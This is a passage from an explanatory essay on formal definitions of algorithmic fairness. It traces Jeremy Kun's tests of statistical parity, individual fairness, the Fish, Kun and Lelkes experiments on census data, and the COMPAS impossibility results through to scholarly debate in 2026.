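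An old survey technique meets this definition. A researcher who wants to know how many people use an illegal drug asks each respondent to flip a coin in secret and tell the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user then says "yes" 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time, so neither answer is more than three times as likely from one as from the other. The researcher can still estimate how many people use the drug: if 35% of a large sample say "yes", about 20% use it, because 25% plus half of 20% is 35%. Anyone can check the guarantee without trusting the researcher's intentions, which is what Kun wanted for the policing algorithm.

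The comparison between privacy and fairness has limits. The survey's privacy guarantee holds regardless of the facts about the respondents. Whether a bank treats applicants fairly, however, often depends on facts about them, such as who would have repaid, and prejudiced labels can hide those facts. The definition of privacy also leaves people to decide whether a factor of three is enough protection, which mathematics cannot settle. A definition of fairness would probably require a similar choice, just as someone had to choose 80% rather than 70% or 90%, even though Kun wanted "the mathematical essence of fairness".

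### Opacity and proof

Kun worried that nobody could tell what a neural network encodes. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) agree that nobody can predict what an algorithm will do just by reading its code. But they argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, because people's reasons are hard to know too. A manager may lie about why they rejected a candidate, or may not know, while an expert can rerun an algorithm with one fact about the candidate changed.

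They imagine a real estate company that has hired few women. The company says it values work experience, which its male applicants have more of, and the plaintiff says this is a pretext. If managers chose by overall impression, their testimony may never settle the matter. If the company used an algorithm, the plaintiff's experts can examine both the program that scores applicants and the training process that produced it. Suppose they find that the scoring program treats men and women alike, but that the company trained it to predict first-year sales, a goal that disadvantages women. Suppose they also find that training it to predict sales over two years would remove the disadvantage and hardly affect total sales. The company would then struggle to defend its choice of goal.

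That evidence would help the worker at the last stage of a disparate-impact case, but it might not be enough under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, which favors the employer whenever the cost of the alternative is reasonably debatable.

Kleinberg and colleagues make their claim on the demanding condition that companies store every component of the algorithm, including the training data, and make it all available for examination. Without rules requiring this, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. The heat list, which outsiders could not check, illustrates the risk.

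A tester also cannot change a fact that the model never receives. If the model is not given an applicant's sex, the tester has to vary clues to it instead. *Small Changes, Big Impact*, the 2026 study of anonymized résumés, detected bias this way by varying languages and hobbies. Such a test can show that a hobby affects the decision, but not, by itself, whether the model inferred the applicant's sex from the hobby or simply gave weight to the hobby.

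The tester must also decide what to hold constant. Comparing men and women with equal experience makes sense if experience is a fair requirement, but the comparison would hide discrimination if earlier employers had kept women out of the relevant jobs. Opacity was a smaller obstacle than Kun feared, at least where experts can get access, but those experts still need to say what they are testing for.

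### Objections to formal definitions

Some critics think that the search for a definition misdirects attention. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects that formal definitions judge one decision in isolation. A university that admits students strictly by grades and test scores treats similar applicants alike, but if black applicants have had worse schools, it also passes that inequality on. A consistent algorithm would do the same. Green would rather reduce the inequalities that exist before the decision and the harm to people it goes against. For the university, that might mean improving schools and making a rejection less damaging to a person's prospects, neither of which would change the algorithm.

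The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, so one has to judge the whole institution that uses it. Courts that jail defendants for crimes they are predicted to commit may wrong them even if the predictions show no racial disparity.

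Narayanan's best example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors test whether its product can predict job performance. One video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when investigators digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool could be equally arbitrary toward every race and still pass a bias audit. Employers also use these tools mostly for low-paid work, so the burden falls on poorer people, and a definition of fairness that covers only one system will miss it.

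The history of the heat list supports this objection. A perfect definition of racial fairness would not have fixed the list's unreliable scores or its treatment of arrests as proof of guilt.

The best reply is that people who want to challenge an institution still need something to measure. The Gradient's essay warns that without a formal theory of bias, anyone can find a contrived reason to call an algorithm unbiased. In his first defense, Wernick promised nothing about the heat list's results, but an auditor with the data could have checked the later claim that people at equal risk got equal scores. Narayanan concedes that findings of bias have sometimes led to changes, as when Amazon abandoned a gender-biased résumé screener and Facebook altered how it targets advertisements. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure, but critics could hardly have applied that pressure without a disparity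 to point to.

Narayanan accepts fairness measures as diagnostics, which can reveal that something is wrong, but not as constraints that a system must satisfy. An auditor could use the measures that way, but in August Kun had hoped for much more, a definition that would model biased decisions "in any setting". Holding a bank to a promise about its loans requires a criterion for those loans, which need not also work for police lists or search suggestions.

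## What happened when Kun tried out a definition?

On 19 October 2015, three months after the essay, Kun tested statistical parity, the simplest formal definition of fairness, in a follow-up post. Math ∩ Programming lists the post as *One definition of algorithmic fairness*. Kun called it exploratory, and in it he found several reasons to think that parity was not enough.

### Statistical parity

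A classifier satisfies statistical parity if a protected group and everyone else receive the favorable decision at about the same rate. Kun measured departures from parity with this formula:

bias = Pr[h(x) = 1 | x outside S] − Pr[h(x) = 1 | x in S]

S is the protected group, which in Kun's example was people who dye their hair teal. x is a person drawn at random from those who come up for a decision. h is the classifier, and h(x) = 1 means x gets the loan. If 30% of other people and 20% of the protected group get loans, the bias is 0.10. A negative bias means the classifier favors the protected group.

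The formula uses only the decisions and each person's group, so a few lines of code can compute it. Kun ran it on US census data in which the label records whether a person earns at least $50,000. The labels had a bias of 0.1963 against women, 0.1582 against divorced people, and −0.0256 against Asian people, which means Asian people were slightly more likely than others to earn that much. These numbers measure differences in American incomes, but a classifier that predicts the labels accurately will have similar biases.

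Kun then wrote a deliberately silly classifier that labels people from India "yes" and everyone else "no". It is useless for predicting income, since only 0.3% of the people in the data come from India. Yet its bias against women is only about 0.003, which Kun did not consider significant.

The bias is that small because almost everybody gets a "no". About a third of the people in the data are women, so Kun's figures imply that roughly 4 in 1,000 men and 1 in 1,000 women get a "yes". A woman's chance is about a quarter of a man's, which would badly fail the 80% rule. Kun describes his measure as the statistical equivalent of the legal doctrine, but he subtracts the two rates instead of dividing them, and the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions when both rates are low.

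Kun also pointed out that parity does not depend on whether the labels are true. If past discrimination has distorted them, enforcing parity will lower a classifier's measured accuracy, because the classifier is scored against the distorted labels. If the labels are right and teal-haired people do repay less often, enforcing parity goes against a fact of nature. Kun replied to the second worry that a society may decide to protect a group anyway, and that parity is then correct by definition. This seems reasonable, but it means legislators choose whether to require parity, and mathematicians can only help carry out that choice.

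### How a bank could cheat

Kun's more serious worry was that a prejudiced bank could satisfy parity and still discriminate. He adapted two examples from Dwork and colleagues. Suppose 100 teal-haired people and 100 others apply for loans, and 30 in each group are creditworthy. If the bank lends to 30 people in each group, the bias is zero whichever applicants it picks.

In the "self-fulfilling prophecy", the bank lends to creditworthy applicants without teal hair but deliberately picks bad risks among the teal-haired. When these borrowers default, the bank can use their record to justify refusing teal-haired people in future. This could happen without malice, because if the bank chose its teal-haired borrowers at random, only about 9 of the 30 would be creditworthy. Dwork and colleagues had heard of something similar in hiring, where auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates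 but pay less attention to whether it interviews the best ones.

In "reverse tokenism", the bank turns down Martha, an excellent applicant with ordinary hair. Rejecting one customer barely changes the approval rates. When a teal-haired applicant complains, the bank points out that even Martha, who was better qualified, didn't get a loan.

Parity for a whole group also allows unequal treatment of people within it. A model may favor women on one feature and penalize them on another, so that the effects cancel out in the overall approval rate. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes to detect this by training a second model to predict people's group from how much each feature contributed to the decision about them. If its predictions are better than chance, features contribute differently to the first model's decisions for different groups,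 even when the approval rates match.

### Fairness to individuals

In the August article for The Conversation, Kun had given a simpler example of the same tension. An algorithm that fills ten jobs by picking applicants at random is as fair as possible to groups, since people of every race and gender have the same chance. Kun thought it was as unfair as possible to individuals, because an extremely talented applicant probably won't get a job.

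The best-known definition of individual fairness is that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Dwork and colleagues expressed this as a condition on every pair of people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

d(x, y) is how much two people, x and y, differ for the purpose of the decision, on a scale from 0 to 1. M(x) is the set of probabilities that the classifier will give x each possible outcome, and D is the distance between two such sets. For a loan, D can be the difference between two people's chances of approval. If d(x, y) is 0.05 for two applicants, their chances may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

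This condition rules out both of the bank's tricks, because the bank would have to give Martha nearly the same chance of approval as other excellent applicants, and creditworthy teal-haired people nearly the same chance as creditworthy people with ordinary hair. It also rules out some normal practices, such as approving everyone with a credit score of 620 or more, because two nearly identical applicants with scores of 619 and 620 would have chances of 0% and 100%. The bank would instead have to use a lottery for middling applicants, with the odds of approval rising gradually with the score.

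Kun's random hiring satisfies the condition, though, because everyone has the same chance and so D is zero for every pair. Kun complained that the algorithm treats very different people alike, and the definition doesn't forbid that. Dwork and colleagues instead rely on the employer to pick, from all the classifiers that meet the condition, the one that best serves its own interests, which will rarely be random hiring.

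Kun wrote that nobody knew whether fairness to groups and fairness to individuals were inherently at odds. Dwork and colleagues had already partly answered this by showing that it depends on how far apart the groups are. If there are as many teal-haired applicants as others, and each can be paired with a different applicant from the other group who is at most 0.2 away, an individually fair classifier's approval rates for the two groups can differ by at most 20 percentage points. Individual fairness therefore guarantees near parity when the groups are close together. When they are far apart, a designer who wants parity has to relax individual fairness between members of different groups, but can keep it within each group.

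All of this depends on the measure of similarity, d, which Dwork and colleagues admitted was among the hardest parts to justify. They wanted it to be public, and imagined a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organization proposing it. Fifteen years later, *Fairness in Machine Learning* (de Raaij, 2026), a set of lecture notes for a Harvard course, still describes the choice of measure as an unsolved problem. One idea in the notes is to ask random people how similar two individuals seem and learn the measure from their answers, which would probably contain the prejudices that the measure is supposed to prevent.

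Kun promised to cover individual fairness in a future post, but that post seems never to have appeared.

### The experiments with Fish and Lelkes

Kun published the research he had mentioned in July. Fish, Kun and Lelkes (2016), in *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy*, looked for a way to reach parity without losing much accuracy. They assumed that the protected attribute should have no connection with the outcome, so they treated any gap in the labels as bias. This is a strong assumption for income and sex, and they acknowledged that some people attribute part of the gap to differences in working hours.

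One of the methods Fish, Kun and Lelkes modified was AdaBoost, which combines many crude rules into a weighted vote. The result is a confidence between −1 and 1, and the classifier outputs "yes" if it is positive. Most of its mistakes occur when the confidence is near zero, so the researchers lowered the threshold slightly for the protected group, a technique they called the shifted decision boundary. If the shift is 0.1, a woman with a confidence of −0.05 gets a "yes" and a man with the same confidence gets a "no". The program uses the shift that achieves parity with the fewest errors.

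For comparison, they also tried random relabeling, which they considered obviously unfair. This method takes the women whom the classifier labeled "no" and randomly changes some of those labels to "yes", with the odds set so that the expected bias is zero. They compared it to closing a pay gap by giving raises to a random group of women.

Bias and error were not enough to fully distinguish a sensible method from a silly one, so the researchers added a third measure, "resilience to random bias". They give everyone a new, meaningless attribute at random and treat the people with one value of it as a protected group. In the training data, they then change 20% of that group's "yes" labels to "no". Among people in the group whose true label is "yes", resilience is the share that the trained classifier still labels "yes". Because the researchers introduced this bias themselves, they know the true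 labels, which they don't with real discrimination.

The census data covered 48,842 people. The last row of the table is calculated from the shares of men (30.4%) and women (10.9%) with high incomes.

| Classifier | Error | Bias against women | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, unmodified | 15.3% | 18.6% | 0.437 |
| AdaBoost, shifted boundary | 18.2% | 0.1% | 0.546 |
| AdaBoost, random relabeling | 20.8% | 0.9% | 0.466 |
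| "No" to everyone | 23.9% | 0% | 0 |

Shifting the boundary nearly eliminated the bias but lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Because of the gap in the labels, even an otherwise perfect classifier could reach parity only if its predictions differed from at least 6.4% of them.

The lottery also came close to parity, and it made fewer errors than one of the published methods in the comparison, whose error was 23.0%. This is the strongest evidence in the paper against parity as a target. A researcher who reported only bias and error could present a lottery as progress. An earlier technique based on decision trees was more accurate than the shifted boundary, with an error of 16.0% and a bias of 0.9%, though its bias varied more from run to run.

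The method did not clearly work on a smaller dataset, the credit records of 1,000 Germans, with people under 25 as the protected group. With AdaBoost, random relabeling had lower error than the shifted boundary (24.3% against 27.5%) and almost the same resilience (0.863 against 0.860), but higher bias (3.8% against 0.3%). Fish and colleagues thought the dataset was too small to support a conclusion.

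The new measure also has a weakness, which is visible in the German data. Resilience counts only the people who should get a "yes", so a bank that approves everyone scores a perfect 1. About 70% of the people in these records were good risks, so that bank would have an error of about 30% and no bias. One version of the shifted boundary, using a different learning method, had an error of 29.8%, a bias of 2.7% and a resilience of 0.862. Even with all three measures, it is hard to tell this version apart from approving everyone. However, Fish and colleagues presented resilience as a minimum requirement rather than a full definition of fairness.

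### Why common definitions conflict

In 2016 a dispute about COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict which defendants will reoffend, showed that a program can be fair by one reasonable definition and unfair by another. The news organization ProPublica correctly reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company that made the program, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups.

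Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this was no coincidence. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that reoffends. Precision is the share of high-risk ratings that turn out to be right. The rates are connected by simple arithmetic:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of reoffenders found

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision, and the program finds the same share of reoffenders in both, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 20%, and in each group 80% of high-risk ratings are right and the program finds 60% of reoffenders. The false positive rates are then 15% and 3.75%.

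| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and rated high risk | 300 | 120 |
| Don't reoffend but rated high risk | 75 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 75 of 500 (15%) | 30 of 800 (3.75%) |

A person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high risk in group A as in group B. Rating another 90 people in group B who will not reoffend as high risk would raise the rate of these mistakes there to 15%, but then only half of that group's high-risk ratings would be right. The program also fails statistical parity, since it rates 37.5% of group A and 15% of group B as high risk.

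In the COMPAS data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Even if precision and the share of reoffenders identified had been equal for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Researchers usually count a new arrest as reoffending, so heavier policing may explain part of the difference in base rates, but the arithmetic applies to the recorded figures whatever their cause.

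Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They required scores to be accurate within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. They also required reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people who don't reoffend. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Nearly meeting them requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a judge's intuition.

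*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already proposed several definitions of fairness and shown that they could not all hold at once. So Kun was right that there was no accepted definition in 2015, but not because nobody had tried to write one.

In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) show that if a score is accurate on average at every level, the violations of the three conditions, suitably weighted, add up to a fixed total. That total is the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups are divided between the two outcomes. In the example above, group A contains 71% of the people who reoffend and 38% of those who don't, so the total is about a third of the mean squared error. A more accurate model therefore has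 less total unfairness, while many of the corrections they tested mostly exchanged one kind of unfairness for another. But violations in opposite directions cancel out in this sum, so a small total doesn't guarantee that each violation is small.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, question the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people respond to penalties, an authority could change the penalties until both groups offend at the same rate, and the conflict between precision and error rates would disappear. But this might require, for example, fining members of one group more than members of the other for the same finding. Many people would consider that more unjust than unequal error rates.

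### When parity hurts the people it should protect

Hardt, who had worked with Dwork on individual fairness, argued in 2016 that parity is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a company can satisfy it by choosing well-qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another at the same rate. This can happen by accident if the company has so little data about a minority that it is practically guessing. Parity is too strong because it forbids even perfect prediction when base rates differ. If 50% of one group and 20% of another would repay a loan, a lender that approved exactly those people would violate parity by 30 percentage points.

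Hardt preferred to require equal error rates, so that people who will repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. That definition allows perfect prediction, but it forbids some imperfect rules that look fair. De Raaij describes a bank that knows each applicant's true probability of repaying and lends to everyone above 75%. In one group the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and in the other from 50% to 100%. The bank applies the same rule to everybody, yet it turns away 56% of the people in the first group who would have repaid and only 42% of those in the second.

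Parity can also leave a protected group worse off than no constraint would. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modeled what happens to borrowers after a bank lends to them. Suppose repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then helps a borrower's score on average only if their chance of repaying is better than two in three. If the bank has to lend to people with an even chance of repaying in order to equalize its approval rates, their scores will fall by 25 points on average.

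Liu and colleagues found that requiring equal approval rates, either overall or among people who would repay, could raise the protected group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. They also found that harm is less likely when the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay. Kun was worried about a similar situation, so their result is a better argument against using parity everywhere than against using it where there is good evidence of prejudice.

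*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer example from medicine, using health survey data on 18,000 Americans to estimate who should be tested for diabetes. Patients benefit from testing if their risk is above about 1.5%, which is true of 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To test 85% of each group, doctors would have to test white patients with a risk as low as 1% and skip Asian patients with a risk of up to 2.5%. Equal testing rates would thus harm some patients in both groups. Hardt's alternative has the same problem, because equalizing the share of diabetics whom doctors fail to test would require similar cutoffs of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients.

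In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use "levelling down" to mean reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. They prefer a minimum standard that the system has to meet for every group. The shifted boundary Kun helped develop doesn't level down on the census data, because the only answers it changes are women's, from "no" to "yes". An employer with ten jobs to fill couldn't use it that way, because every extra "yes" for one group would take a job from the other.

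### Where scholars stand in 2026

There is still no agreed definition of fairness. De Raaij counts dozens proposed over the past decade and contrasts them with differential privacy, which researchers broadly accept as the right definition of privacy.

Matsui Smola and Smola argue that agreeing on a list of criteria would not help either. Each criterion compares one average between two groups. They prove that if the groups' data differ at all, a classifier can pass every test on a finite list and still fail some other test. But under their theorem, any difference between the groups counts as a possible violation, even one in average height. Few people think fairness requires groups to be identical in every respect, and the theorem doesn't distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't.

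Philosophers disagree about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports that Hedden thinks only one of the common statistical measures is necessary for fairness, which is that a score should correspond to the same real risk in every group. Hu replied in 2025 that a score can't do this for every group a person belongs to unless it is perfectly accurate. For instance, a score might correspond to the same risk for black and white defendants but not for young and old ones.

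Babic and Johnson King, also writing in 2025, hold that fairness means caring equally about each group, and they treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as evidence of unequal care. In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, the program wrongly rates 75 people in group A as high risk and misses 200 reoffenders. In group B, it wrongly rates 30 people as high risk and misses 80 reoffenders. The ratio is 3 to 8 in both groups, so the program passes their test, although it fails ProPublica's by a factor of four.

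Others think the answer depends on what happens to the people a program selects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a program that wrongly rates more black than white prisoners as high risk. This seems unfair to the black prisoners if a high rating keeps them in prison, but not if it gets them access to helpful services. The error rates are the same in both cases, so no definition based on error rates alone could distinguish them.
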